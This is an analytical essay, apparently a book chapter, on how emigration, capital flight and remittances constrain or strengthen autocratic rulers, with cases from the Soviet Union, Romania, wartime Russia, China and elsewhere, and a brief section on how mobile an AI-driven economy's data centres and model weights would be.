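Defenders of the amendment credit it with that record. They argue that Moscow let more people go in 1978 and 1979 because it still hoped for a waiver, and that the amendment kept emigration on the agenda of every negotiation. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* reports their claim that it was instrumental in freeing many tens of thousands. Many refuseniks also supported it, at considerable risk, since the state regarded such support as economic sabotage. Their letters show what they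 wanted, but they knew no better than anyone else what the Politburo would have done without the law.

The two accounts can be reconciled. A trade offer raises *D*, what a ruler loses by keeping people in. Suppose the Soviet leaders would lose 5 by letting people go and only 2 by holding them, so they hold them. If a trade deal worth 4 depends on emigration, they would lose 6 by holding people, so they let them go. If Congress then caps the credits and the deal is worth only 1, they would lose 3 by holding people, so they hold them again. Kissinger's objection fits too. If the full deal is still available but giving way in public is humiliating, the leaders may lose 7 by letting people go, and they will refuse the deal.

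The offer also had to be believable. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States would not have granted a waiver no matter how many Jews left. In *Trade With the Soviet Union*, a letter to Jackson released in October 1980, Carter ruled out any change to section 402 while Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan and the denials of emigration continued. So the Soviet government had little trade to lose by restricting emigration. On this reading, the amendment worked together with détente and lost most of its force when détente ended.

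The yearly totals cannot prove this, because nobody knows how many people would have left without the amendment. They also don't measure how many wanted to leave. Between 1968 and 1979 relatives in Israel sent invitations to 598,100 Soviet Jews, of whom 228,700 got out, according to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*. Some of the other 370,000 or so had been refused, but some had never applied and may have wanted the invitation only as insurance. Nor do the totals show who left. Emigration stayed high while officials were collecting the education tax because most emigrants had no degree to pay for.

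The totals rule out any simple claim that the law made emigration rise or fall. It applied to the Soviet Union without a waiver for almost sixteen years, during which emigration rose fourfold, nearly stopped and then reached 200,000 a year. Gorbachev's changes explain the last rise better than anything in American law. He wanted arms agreements and Western money, but he was also loosening controls on Soviet citizens generally. By 1990, many Jews were leaving because they feared economic collapse and a revival of popular antisemitism.

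### Promises at Helsinki and payments to Romania

Besides trade, Western governments could offer to accept Europe's post-war borders. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975, did this, and that was the main reason the Soviet Union wanted it. In exchange, the Soviet government promised to treat requests for family reunification in a positive and humanitarian spirit. The act was not a treaty and set no penalty for breaking it, so its force came from later conferences where governments reviewed one another's conduct. *The Right to Leave, November 1977* (2024), from A Chronicle of Current Events, records that in 1977 Soviet dissidents asked the states meeting in Belgrade to help reunite a child with his mother abroad.

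Soviet officials used the Helsinki promise against applicants. They refused visas to people who would be leaving parents behind, arguing that this would divide a family and so violate the agreement, according to JTA's *USSR Using Helsinki Accords As Excuse to Withhold Emigration Visas*. A decade later, under a different Soviet leadership but with the text of the agreement unchanged, the head of Moscow's visa office cited the Helsinki process as a reason for making reunification easier, according to JTA's *OVIR Official Says USSR is Easing Family Reunification Process*. Refuseniks could quote the agreement, and reformers could use it as a respectable reason to give way. It worked better when money accompanied it, as with the West German loans to East Germany.

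Romania's communist government sold exit permits. West Germany paid it for each ethnic German it released, at a higher rate for the better educated. More than 200,000 had left this way by 1989. Israel paid for the release of Jews, at first partly in livestock and farm equipment. The historian Radu Ioanid, in *The Ransom of the Jews* (2005), counts about 40,000 people sold to Israel under Nicolae Ceaușescu between 1968 and 1989, for about $112 million, or roughly $2,800 each.

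These payments reliably got people out, but they did not restrain Ceaușescu. They made *L* negative, since he gained from each departure. He could charge for exit permits only because Romanians were not free to leave without them. A ruler in that position has good reason to keep the border closed to anyone whose exit has not been paid for.

Romania also shows Jackson–Vanik working as its sponsors had hoped. In November 1982 Ceaușescu imposed an education tax of his own, payable in foreign currency. President Ronald Reagan announced that Romania would lose its favorable trading status the following summer, and Ceaușescu dropped the tax. Unlike the Soviet Union, Romania had held that status since 1975, and losing it would have hurt. Even so, Ceaușescu gave it up himself in 1988, when American criticism had spread from emigration to his treatment of Romanians at home.

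### What made the pressure work

Outside pressure got results when the ruler wanted something the foreign government could withhold. In 1973 Brezhnev wanted a trade agreement and a successful summit, and the education tax on emigrants earned him almost nothing. The Jackson-Vanik amendment had much less effect on Cuba and North Korea. In 2005 they were the only two countries it still denied normal trading status, and other American sanctions would have blocked most of their trade with the United States anyway.

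Outside pressure also depended on people in the United States who kept campaigning for it. The amendment's supporters included Jewish organisations, trade unions and anti-communist politicians, and refuseniks took great risks to keep them informed. When some Jewish leaders wavered after meeting Nixon in April 1973, a letter from activists in Moscow reached them within days and helped to restore their support. According to JTA's timeline of the movement, 250,000 people rallied in Washington in December 1987, on the eve of Gorbachev's summit with Reagan. A Russian or Uzbek who wanted to leave but had no relatives or community abroad to take up the case could expect no comparable support. Jerry Goodman, who had directed the main American organisation, later said he didn't think it could do the same again.

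They campaigned for the right to leave, and the amendment's conditions covered only that right. A government could meet them while continuing to imprison critics who wanted to stay. The KGB seems to have encouraged some religious and nationalist Jews to go, along with people who had criminal records. Pressure of this kind can open a way out of a country without making the ruler govern any better for the people who remain.

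The emigrants also needed somewhere to go. Israel admitted Jews and their close relatives without limit, but from the late 1970s most emigrants used their Israeli visas to reach the United States instead. In 1989, as the Soviet Union was lifting its controls, the United States set a quota of 50,000 Soviet immigrants a year, according to Heitman's *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads*. The next year about 6,500 Soviet Jews left for the United States and 185,200 for Israel. Without Israel, most of that year's emigrants would have had no country to take them.

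## How much does losing skilled people hurt a regime?

When a skilled worker emigrates, the state loses the taxes he would have paid and the work he would have done in its hospitals, factories or army. The cost of his education is a poor measure of this loss, because the state has already spent that money whether he leaves or stays. Still, people commonly think about brain drain, the loss of skilled people through emigration, in terms of that cost, and the Soviet education tax charged emigrants on the same basis.

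Suppose an engineer who emigrates would have paid 20,000 a year in tax and used 5,000 a year in public services for another twenty years. If nobody can replace her, the state loses 300,000. Adding the cost of her degree would count the same loss twice, because the state paid for the degree to get that return. If the state can spend 60,000 and five years training someone who would otherwise have contributed little, it loses 135,000, which is the training cost plus five years of her net contributions. If an unemployed engineer takes over her job the next week, the state loses almost nothing.

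When skilled people leave, the country may lose much more than the treasury does, and the ruler may lose much less. A closed hospital ward hurts him only if patients and their families can make trouble for him, but he will soon notice if nobody can repair his radars. He may also gain from emigration if it removes a critic or frees a job or flat for a loyal supporter. Cuba, for instance, took over emigrants' houses.

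Much of the damage from losing skilled people comes late. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs 2022) cites research on German universities, where the loss of academics under the Nazis and in wartime bombing lowered output for decades, while places that lost only buildings recovered sooner. An entrenched ruler ought to care more about such damage than a politician facing an election in two years, because he expects to still be in power when it appears. But if he is fighting a war or fears a coup, he may have to put immediate needs first.

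### Can the chance to emigrate raise education at home?

Some economists argue that emigration can increase the number of skilled people in a country, which they call brain gain. If a nursing diploma offers a chance of a job abroad, more people will study nursing, and not all of them will leave. Suppose 100 people in a town train as nurses when nobody can emigrate, but 140 do when emigration is possible for some. If 30 then leave, the town has 110 nurses, but if 50 leave, it has only 90.

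The economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States admitted more foreign nurses in the early 2000s, nursing schools in the Philippines expanded, and about nine additional nurses qualified for each one who left. Many of the additional nurses had switched from other subjects, so some of the gain in nurses came from a loss to other professions.

Fiji is a more relevant case because politics drove the emigration. After two military coups in 1987, Fijians of Indian descent began leaving in large numbers, and countries such as Australia preferred educated immigrants. Satish Chand and Michael Clemens found that the Indian community then invested so much more in higher education that Fiji ended up with more graduates, even after subtracting those who left.

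Michel Beine, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport compared 127 countries and estimated that more lose than gain from skilled emigration. The countries that gain tend to have few educated people, of whom only a small share leave. Russia already sends a large share of its young people to university, so it has less to gain. Wachs also doubts that people driven out by a war will bring home contacts and ideas, as other emigrants often do.

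### How many Russians left, and how many returned?

Russia has not disclosed how many people left after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most left either straight after the invasion or that September, when President Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 men. Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko, in *Russia’s 650,000 wartime emigres*, gathered figures from almost 70 countries for The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet. They found at least 650,000 people still abroad in July 2024. The true number is probably higher, because the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, among others, did not reply. Kamalov, Kostenko and colleagues (2023), in *In Their Own Voice*, put departures at more than 1.3 million, but that count can include people who soon went home.

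Estimates of returns differ even more widely. Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko and Meduza's *less sadness more frustration* (2025) report these:

| Who made the estimate | Basis | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's communications minister, May 2022 | Location of SIM cards | 80% of those who left straight after the invasion |
| Putin, summer 2023 | "Conservative estimates" | Half |
| Finion, a Moscow relocation firm, 2024 | Its own data | 40–45% of those who left in 2022 |
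| RANEPA, a Russian state academy | Study of people who left after the invasion | 10% |
| OutRush, a survey project run by sociologists abroad | Emigrants surveyed | 8% between summer 2023 and summer 2024 |

Mironenko's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* reports OutRush's conclusion that 6 to 8 per cent of emigrants return each year and roughly as many others leave. These figures are easier to believe than the higher ones from the government and relocation firms, because the government wanted to show that people were coming back and the firms serve mainly the well-off. However, people who return to Russia may stop answering a survey run from abroad.

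About 80 per cent of the emigrants in these surveys had a university education, most were between 20 and 40, and more than four in ten worked in technology. These shares are approximate because OutRush has no list of all emigrants from which to draw a random sample. Even if all 650,000 emigrants had been employed, they would have made up only 0.85 per cent of Russia's workforce, so the loss depends much more on who left than on how many people did.

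### What did Russian technology and science lose?

Russia's communications ministry said that about 10 per cent of the country's IT workers, more than 100,000 people, left in 2022 and did not return. Recruiters told The Bell that banks and technology companies were struggling to fill middle and senior posts (*Russia's IT exodus and the Kremlin's futile efforts to reverse it*).

Wachs's independent evidence supports the ministry's figure. In November 2022 he rechecked the profiles of 15,543 active programmers who had listed a Russian location in early 2021 on GitHub, a website where people write software together. By then 11.1 per cent listed another country, compared with 2.8 per cent of programmers from ten other countries in the region. A further 13.2 per cent of the Russian group had removed their location or entered one he could not identify. Some of them may have emigrated, while others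 may have stayed in Russia and hidden this from foreign clients.

The programmers who left had also been more productive, averaging 418 contributions over the two years before the first count, compared with 301 for those who stayed. They accounted for a fifth of all Russian collaborations with foreigners. Wachs mapped who worked with whom and found that removing the leavers broke the network into significantly more separate pieces than removing the same number of people at random. When a firm loses such people, those who remain may get less done, an effect that counting departures would not capture.

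Some emigrants kept working for Russian companies after they left. In the surveys that Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko cite, 43 per cent had worked for Russian companies before leaving. That share fell to 17 per cent by September 2022 and 13 per cent by the following summer. State-backed companies contributed to the decline by restricting remote work in an attempt to keep staff in the country.

A smaller share of scientists left. Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, estimates from publication records that Russia lost about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers a year between 2022 and 2024. Losses were greatest in physics, computer science and mathematics. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) found losses of 1 to 3 per cent at top universities, using a different database whose members are often slow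 to update their listed employer.

Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, counts more than 5,500 scholars who left Russia permanently in 2023. That is probably too many, because the data end in 2023 and the count therefore includes anyone who returned in 2024. Ding also finds that the number of scholars publishing from inside Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. The 2023 departures equal less than a tenth of that fall, so most of it must have other causes, such as sanctions, lost foreign partners and delays before new papers enter the database.

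The same caution applies to Russia's share of the world's scientific publications, which had doubled in the decade before the war. It fell from 3.9 to 3 per cent in 2022, according to Re: Russia (2024). Emigration may not explain the whole fall, because the physicists who stayed also lost their foreign equipment.

### What did the Kremlin offer to keep them?

The Russian government responded to the loss of programmers with tax breaks for technology firms, subsidised mortgages for their staff and exemptions from mobilisation for specialists in critical industries. Members of parliament proposed harsher measures, including confiscating emigrants' property and raising their taxes. The government did not bring back Soviet exit visas, but a 2023 law forbids men to leave once the army has summoned them. Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko think the Kremlin probably believes that Soviet and East German controls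 did more harm than good. It also seems to hope that Western countries will not admit many Russians.

The Russian government changed its policy because skilled people were leaving. Much like Mexico's governments between 1876 and 1929, it treated people with scarce skills well and everyone else much as before. It gave up some revenue and some potential soldiers, but it did not end the war or release its critics from prison. It also continued to frighten scientists. Novaya Gazeta Europe suggests that treason cases against physicists drove more researchers abroad.

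Many of the skilled people Russia needed also opposed the regime, so losing them hurt Putin less than it hurt the economy. East German officials could let pensioners leave and refuse doctors, but in Russia programmers and protesters were often the same people. *Do Incentives Matter When Politics Drive Emigration?* (2026), from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, reports that about 80 per cent of emigrants gave political reasons for leaving and that most had some experience of protest or civic work. In March 2022 Putin said that a "self-purification" of society would strengthen the country.

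### What would bring emigrants back?

Emil Kamalov and his colleagues tested whether such a government can recover the people it has lost. Since March 2022 they have surveyed about 21,000 Russian emigrants in about 100 countries, in five rounds, and asked whether they would return if certain political changes happened in Russia. *Reversing Brain Drain from Autocracies*, by Kamalov and Sergeeva, describes 500 interviews and a conjoint experiment with 7,500 of the emigrants. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of an imagined situation so that they can separate the effect of, say, a job offer from that of a change of government.

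| Imagined change in Russia | Emigrants who would return |
|---|---|
| The war continues, with exemptions from the draft | No increase |
| The war ends and the regime stays | About 5% |
| The war ends with a political amnesty and the regime stays | About 15% |
| Pro-democratic forces take power | About 40% |

If these shares held for all 650,000 emigrants, ending the war would bring back about 32,000 people, adding an amnesty would bring back about 97,000, and democracy about 260,000. People were less likely to return if they had a good job or a path to citizenship abroad, and more likely to return if democracy declined in the host country. IT workers and scientists were about as unwilling as other professionals to return without democracy.

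Draft exemptions may have failed partly because emigrants did not trust them. Putin can cancel an exemption as easily as he grants it, and many respondents gave the regime's volatility as a reason to stay away. Ivetta Sergeeva, one of the researchers, pointed out that many had also accepted lower incomes and status by leaving (The Moscow Times, 2023), so money alone was unlikely to win them back.

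Answers to hypothetical questions do not reliably predict behaviour. About 8 per cent of emigrants went home in one year while the war continued, more than the 5 per cent who said they would return if there were peace. Many of those who returned had failed to find good jobs abroad or missed home. The survey also covers only people who left, so it cannot show how many programmers stayed in Russia because of the Kremlin's mortgages and exemptions. These offers may have worked better on those who stayed than on those who left.

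Even so, the results show why Putin has little reason to make a large concession. Democracy would bring back the most people but would also end his rule. An amnesty would bring back some specialists along with people who had opposed him. Kamalov and Sergeeva (2024) argue that the Kremlin would do better to lure back selected people while continuing to press "troublemakers" abroad.

### Belarus, Hong Kong and Venezuela

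Belarus lost an even larger share of its programmers than Russia did. Of the 2,343 in Wachs's data, 16.8 per cent listed another country by November 2022, and nearly half of those listed Poland. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) explains that the exodus began after President Alexander Lukashenko crushed the protests of 2020, so Wachs's count, which starts in February 2021, misses the earliest departures. Lukashenko had courted the technology industry, one of the country's few modern successes, with low taxes for years, but this did not protect it once its people opposed him. In 2020 the police arrested four managers of the software company PandaDoc after its co-founder offered to help police officers who resigned. In 2023 Lukashenko stopped embassies from renewing passports, so emigrants had to risk coming home to get a new one.

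Hong Kong's government openly treated the loss of skilled people as a problem. China imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, and in October 2022 the city's chief executive, John Lee, told legislators that the workforce had shrunk by about 140,000 in two years. He then offered visas to high earners and graduates of leading universities. By early 2025 about 200,000 people had arrived under the city's talent schemes, most of them from mainland China. They made up much of the loss in numbers, though they may not replace every experienced nurse or teacher. A government that can recruit from outside has less reason to satisfy its existing residents, and Hong Kong's did not relax its political controls. It passed a further security law in 2024.

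Venezuela lost far more skilled people and had much less success in replacing them. Nearly eight million people have left, roughly a quarter of the population. After a strike in 2002–03, Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company, nearly half its staff, and many of its engineers went to work abroad. Output fell from about three million barrels a day around 2000 to well under one million in 2020. Poor investment, corruption and American sanctions also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the loss of engineers.

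Health care suffered too. The Pan American Health Organization reported in 2018 that about 22,000 doctors had left Venezuela, a third of the number registered in 2014. The government already had thousands of Cuban medical workers, whom it paid for largely in oil. Its main concession came around 2019, when Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, relaxed price controls and let people trade in dollars. The currency's collapse explains that change better than the loss of doctors does. Maduro stayed in power until American forces seized him in 2026.

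### Emigration after democratic decline in Israel and Europe

Skilled people also leave countries where elections still matter. In *Voting with Their Feet*, Razin (2025) compared emigration from Israel and 29 other OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, before and after 2017. Israeli emigration rose relative to the others, and he attributes this to the weakening of democratic institutions.

The size of the effect is unclear. Razin describes the same result as both a rise of about 7 per cent and a rise of one percentage point in emigrants' share of the labour force. He says that share is normally 3 to 4 per cent, so a 7 per cent rise would be only about a quarter of a point. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Razin dates the start of the decline to a corruption investigation of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, about six years before the government tried to curb the courts,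 and the years between include the pandemic.

Razin finds that emigration across the OECD, relative to the labour force, was about 55 per cent higher after a turn from liberal to illiberal government. Hungary is one of his main cases, and he dates its turn to 2010. But in May 2011 Germany and Austria lifted their remaining restrictions on Hungarian workers, which would have raised emigration under any government.

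In 2019 Poland's government exempted most workers under 26 from income tax, partly to keep them in the country, while continuing to weaken the independence of the courts. Hungary introduced a similar exemption for people under 25 in 2022, and both governments gave up some revenue while keeping their new powers.

In March 2023, Netanyahu suspended his plans to overhaul Israel's courts after mass protests, a general strike and threats by military reservists to stop serving. The reservists included pilots, whom the air force could not quickly replace. Parliament still passed part of the plans that July. Emigration had little to do with the delay, because the people who won it were still in the country.

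## Does the flight of money restrain rulers?

A programmer who leaves Moscow needs a job, a flat and a country that will admit him, but he needs only a foreign bank to move his savings. Montesquieu based his hopes for better government on this difference. He credited medieval Jewish merchants, whom princes used to rob and torture, with inventing the bill of exchange. He repeats a story that King John of England had a man's teeth pulled, one a day, until the man handed over ten thousand marks of silver. With a bill, a merchant in Bordeaux could pay a local banker and receive a letter ordering the banker's partner in Amsterdam to pay him the same sum there. He could then flee without carrying silver that anyone could seize.

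Hirschman recounts that Adam Smith applied the idea to taxes. An official can measure a field, but he can find out what a merchant owns only by prying into his affairs, and the merchant may then move his capital to a country that leaves him alone. If he does, the country he leaves also loses the jobs that the capital supported.

As the philosopher Céline Spector explains, Montesquieu thought commerce could keep a moderate state from becoming a despotism but could not make a despotism moderate. His example was Russia, which wanted foreign trade. That trade depended on bills of exchange, but Russian subjects could not send property abroad without permission. By his account, the empress expelled the Jews in 1745 for sending abroad the money of people she had banished to Siberia.

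### Bargaining with people whose wealth can leave

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, generalise from the English crown's need to listen to its merchants. They argue that the more easily taxpayers can move their assets, the more influence over policy a ruler may give them in return for revenue.

Suppose a kingdom's farms earn 100 a year and its merchants also earn 100. The king can take up to 60 from the farms before the farmers stop planting. The merchants will leave if he takes more than 20, so he can raise 80. If he needs 100 for a war, raising the merchants' tax would only lose him the 20 they already pay. But if he gives them control over how he spends the money, and they value that control at 20 a year, they will stay and pay 40. He doesn't offer the farmers control because he can take their 60 without it.

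The result changes if he has to tax everyone at the same rate. A rate of 20 per cent brings in 40, while 60 per cent brings in 60 from the farms alone, so he chooses the higher rate and lets the merchants go. If the merchants earned 300 instead of 100, the lower rate would bring in 80, so he would choose it and the farmers would benefit too. Mobile wealth therefore protects other people only if there is a lot of it and the ruler can't tax its owners separately.

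Medieval England offers some evidence. *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2017) found, in data on 554 towns, that merchant towns were especially likely to win the right to collect their own taxes and enforce the law. But the king may have granted that right because trade was hard to measure, even if no merchant would have left. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, who study how war and trade gave rise to parliaments, list mobile wealth and better information as separate advantages that elites could have over a ruler.

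*Taxing the rich leads to representative government* (Boucoyannis, 2015) gives a rival explanation. Between 1154 and 1216 the English crown taxed its nobles more heavily than ever before. Boucoyannis argues that this made them insist on attending Parliament, and that Parliament therefore took root more firmly in England than elsewhere. The nobles' wealth was mostly land, which they could not take abroad, but they could fight. In 1215, after John had lost a war in France, they forced him to accept Magna Carta. Subjects of a modern entrenched regime rarely have private armies, so they are more likely to depend on the kind of bargaining that Bates and Lien describe.

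### Does mobile wealth make democracy less frightening to the rich?

*Empirical Evidence*, a chapter of Boix's 2003 book *Democracy and Redistribution*, extends the argument from taxes to changes of regime. Suppose keeping a dictatorship in power costs the rich 20 of every 100 they earn. If their wealth is in land, a democratic majority might tax away 50, so the rich support the dictator. If they can move their wealth abroad whenever taxes exceed 15, voters have reason to stop at 15, and democracy then costs the rich less than dictatorship.

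Boix tested this on records of political regimes going back to the nineteenth century. He found that democracy was more likely where incomes were fairly equal and wealth was mobile, and that conflict was most intense where wealth was unequal and fixed in place. He could not observe mobility directly, so he inferred it from measures such as the size of the farming sector and dependence on oil. These measures are imperfect because oil revenue also pays for police, and farming countries are often poor.

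In the late twentieth century, unequal dictatorships that were open to foreign finance were more likely to become democratic than those that were closed to it. One explanation is that rich people with investments in many countries have less at stake in who governs their own. But governments that open their financial systems may already be loosening other controls, so financial openness may not be the cause.

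Latin America does not fit Boix's argument well. *Democratic spillovers* (Silve 2015) points out that capital became more mobile both in seventeenth-century England and in Latin America after 1950, but that parliaments gained power in England while efforts to strengthen them in Latin America often failed. In both places the owners of capital won lower taxes and safer property. England's parliament represented wealthy people like themselves, but a democratic one in Latin America would have represented the poor, so owners there preferred informal ties with the government. Singapore, which one party has governed since 1959, is another exception. It attracts enormous amounts of foreign money by treating investors well.

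### Exit visas for money

A ruler who does not want to bargain can use capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money or assets across a border. They restrict the movement of money much as exit visas restrict the movement of people. Under a surrender rule, exporters must sell the foreign currency they earn to the state or to domestic banks. A quota limits how much each person can take out in a year. The state may also require approval for each large transfer, which lets it favour some owners over others.

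Russia imposed capital controls, including limits and approval requirements, after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, roughly half the total, and Russians queued to withdraw dollars. The central bank more than doubled its interest rate to 20 per cent, and Putin ordered exporters to exchange 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles. The government stopped residents from sending foreign currency to their own accounts abroad and foreigners from selling Russian shares. Travellers could take out no more than $10,000 in cash. The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar before the invasion to about 120 in March, but by May it was stronger than before the war.

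The controls stopped a panic, but they were only partly responsible for that recovery. Russia was still selling oil and gas at high prices while sanctions reduced its imports, so it earned far more foreign currency than it could spend. The controls also did not keep wealth in Russia. By July individuals could again send up to $1 million a month abroad, and the central bank recorded a net private outflow of more than $200 billion for 2022, roughly three times the previous year's. The trade surplus helps explain this outflow, because a country that sells more abroad than it buys has to hold the difference in foreign assets. The central bank could no longer safely hold dollars or euros, so companies and households ended up with much of the surplus.

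Putin offered no political concession to stop the outflow. Western sanctions had also weakened the threat to leave, because many of the richest Russians could no longer use their money in London or on the Riviera, though they could still take it to Dubai. The government also made money from the departure of foreign companies, as Romania had from selling exit permits. From late 2022, these companies needed official approval to sell their Russian businesses and had to accept half the assessed value or less. Soon they had to pay a share to the treasury as well. The buyers were often businessmen on good terms with the Kremlin.

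China has controlled capital for much longer. Since 2007 it has let each citizen buy up to $50,000 of foreign currency a year. People evade this limit by pooling their quotas, so twenty relatives and friends can move $1 million for one of them. Companies can overpay a foreign supplier who keeps the extra money for them abroad, and some people use cryptocurrency.

In August 2015 China slightly devalued the yuan, and many people who expected a larger fall hurried to move their money out of the country. China's foreign reserves fell from nearly $4 trillion in mid-2014 to just below $3 trillion in January 2017. Part of that drop came from companies repaying dollar debts and from changes in the value of the other currencies China held, so it overstates how much money fled.

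In late 2016 Chinese officials began to examine transfers of $5 million or more and to block foreign purchases they considered suspect, such as hotels and football clubs. From January 2017 anyone using the $50,000 personal quota had to promise not to spend the money on foreign property or securities. Reserves stopped falling that year. The government has kept the quota and tightened the checks. Since January 2026 banks have had to verify the details of anyone sending more than 5,000 yuan, about $700, abroad in a single transfer.

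These controls set back China's effort to get foreigners to use the yuan more widely. The currency's share of international payments fell from 2.8 per cent in August 2015 to below 2 per cent by late 2017. The government accepted that setback and gave the owners of capital no political rights in return. It could also detain owners whose money had already left. In January 2017 the billionaire financier Xiao Jianhua disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel into mainland custody, and in 2022 a Shanghai court sentenced him to thirteen years in prison.

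Capital controls are usually a much easier way for a ruler to prevent exit than a border wall. They need bank clerks rather than armed guards, and most citizens have too little money to notice them. In the four-part test, money can leave easily and almost any country will accept it, but *D* is often low.

### Whom does mobile money protect?

Democratic governments sometimes yield to capital flight more than dictators do. François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981 with a programme of nationalisation, higher wages and a tax on wealth. Money left the country, and his government devalued the franc three times in less than two years. In March 1983 it limited French tourists to spending 2,000 francs a year abroad. It then cut public spending and gave up much of its programme. The trade deficit and the wish to keep the franc tied to other European currencies also influenced this change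 of policy, but the case fits Hirschman's complaint that capital flight lets the rich veto reforms.

Hirschman expected the threat of capital flight to restrain rulers less in the largest and most powerful countries, whose capitalists feel they have nowhere else to go. These capitalists instead try to influence public opinion and policy, and accept some reforms to show that capitalism can improve. An entrenched regime that controls a very large economy may also have less to fear from capital flight than one that controls a small economy, but its capitalists can't safely campaign against it.

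Foreign banks can also strengthen a ruler by storing his own wealth. If his circle could extract an extra 30 a year from the country's businesses, but the damage would cost their own businesses 40, they would hold back. If they first moved three-quarters of their wealth abroad, the same damage would cost them only 10, and they would gain by going ahead. Silve reaches this conclusion in a model where the elite can move its assets abroad but nobody else can move assets or labour. Safe investments in foreign democracies then lead to higher taxes and more corruption at home, and may help the elite avoid sharing power. If ordinary people can move either, the result reverses and the elite has to take less.

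Money abroad might instead make a ruler more willing to give up power, since he can live on it in exile. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who had hidden a fortune in Switzerland, flew to Hawaii in 1986 rather than fight to the end. But despite his fortune, he held on until much of his army had turned against him and the United States had urged him to go.

Oil gives a ruler both an asset that can't leave the country and proceeds that he can easily send abroad. The economists Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and their colleagues compared oil revenues with bank deposits in tax havens. They estimated that about 15 per cent of autocratic oil states' windfall from rising prices ends up in secret accounts, and found no comparable effect in democracies. The data don't identify the accounts' final owners, but deposits rose most when rulers faced political risk, which suggests that people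 close to power were insuring themselves.

### How mobile would an AI economy be?

If AI systems did much of a country's work, more of its income would come from data centres, which are in some ways more like oilfields than bills of exchange. The buildings can't move, and neither can the power stations and transmission lines that supply them. Owners can move the chips, which make up much of the cost, by lorry or aircraft. But the chips are useful only at a site with enough electricity and cooling, and a very large new grid connection can take years.

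The models that run on the chips are far easier to move. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. But somebody who flees with the weights still needs enough chips elsewhere to run them. Contracts can move too, since a company in Paris can often buy the same service from a data centre in Norway.

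Investors have the most power before they build, when several governments may offer them cheap land and electricity. Once they have spent the money, a ruler can raise their taxes or seize the site. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, an idea they developed largely from studying mines and oil. In 2007, for example, Hugo Chávez demanded majority control of Venezuela's large heavy-oil projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and left, and Venezuela kept the oil.

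Unlike oil, chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. Suppose a data centre earns 10 a year until its chips need replacing after five years. A ruler who seizes it gets 50, but nobody will then sell him new chips. If he takes only 3 a year in tax, the owner keeps replacing the chips, and the ruler collects 60 over twenty years. An entrenched ruler who expects to last that long has reason to tax the data centre rather than seize it. A ruler who expects to fall within ten years would collect at most 30 in tax, so he does better to seize it.

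This restraint comes mostly from chip suppliers. It disappears if the ruler can make good chips himself or buy them from a friendly state. Even where it holds, it gives him a reason to treat data centre owners well, which he could do without conceding anything to the rest of the population.

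## Do emigrants weaken the regime they left?

Emigrants send part of what they earn to relatives at home. *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright, 2018) reports that developing countries received $445 billion in these remittances in 2016, compared with $646 billion in foreign direct investment. In Tajikistan, where a large share of working men have jobs in Russia, remittances averaged 35 per cent of GDP between 2010 and 2018. Emigrants also pass on opinions, and a few spend years campaigning against the government they left. If these activities weaken the ruler, *L* keeps growing after people have left, and he has more reason to fear emigration than the loss of their work alone would give him.

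### Who gains from the money emigrants send?

A family whose son sends money from Dubai can pay for its own medicine, which may also help the government. Suppose the government has a budget of 100 and spends 60 on clinics and schools and 40 on jobs and favours for its supporters. Once enough families pay doctors themselves, it can cut clinics and schools to 45 without causing much anger and spend 55 on its supporters.

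Ahmed (2012), in *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, argues that foreign aid and remittances help autocrats stay in power. In data on 97 countries from 1975 to 2004, autocratic governments fell less often, and faced major discontent less often, when their countries received more of this income. Stable countries might attract more money, so Ahmed also used changes in the price of oil. When oil is expensive, Gulf states give more aid to poor Muslim countries without oil, and migrants working in the Gulf send more home. The rulers of the receiving countries can't set the oil price, so their hold on power can't be the cause of the extra money. Ahmed again found that the money kept autocrats in office, and that their governments spent less on welfare.

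This method has trouble separating aid from remittances, because higher oil prices raise both. A ruler can pay his police with a Saudi grant, but he doesn't control the wages that a bricklayer in Riyadh sends home to his wife. In Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch on Migration's Potential to Topple Dictatorships* (2022), Wright bases his case on this distinction, arguing that money controlled by citizens gives them more power, while money that goes to governments leaves citizens with less.

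Ruling parties often buy loyalty with small benefits, such as a bag of rice or a minor job. Families who receive money from abroad can turn these down, and a family member can afford to lose a day's pay to join a demonstration. Escribà-Folch and colleagues examined protest in 102 countries from 1976 to 2010 and found that remittances made it more likely in autocracies but not in democracies. In 2008 survey data from eight African autocracies, they also found that people who received remittances were more likely to protest, but only in districts that favoured the opposition. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the money led them to protest. They may have protested because of what relatives abroad told them, or because the family already disliked the government before anyone left.

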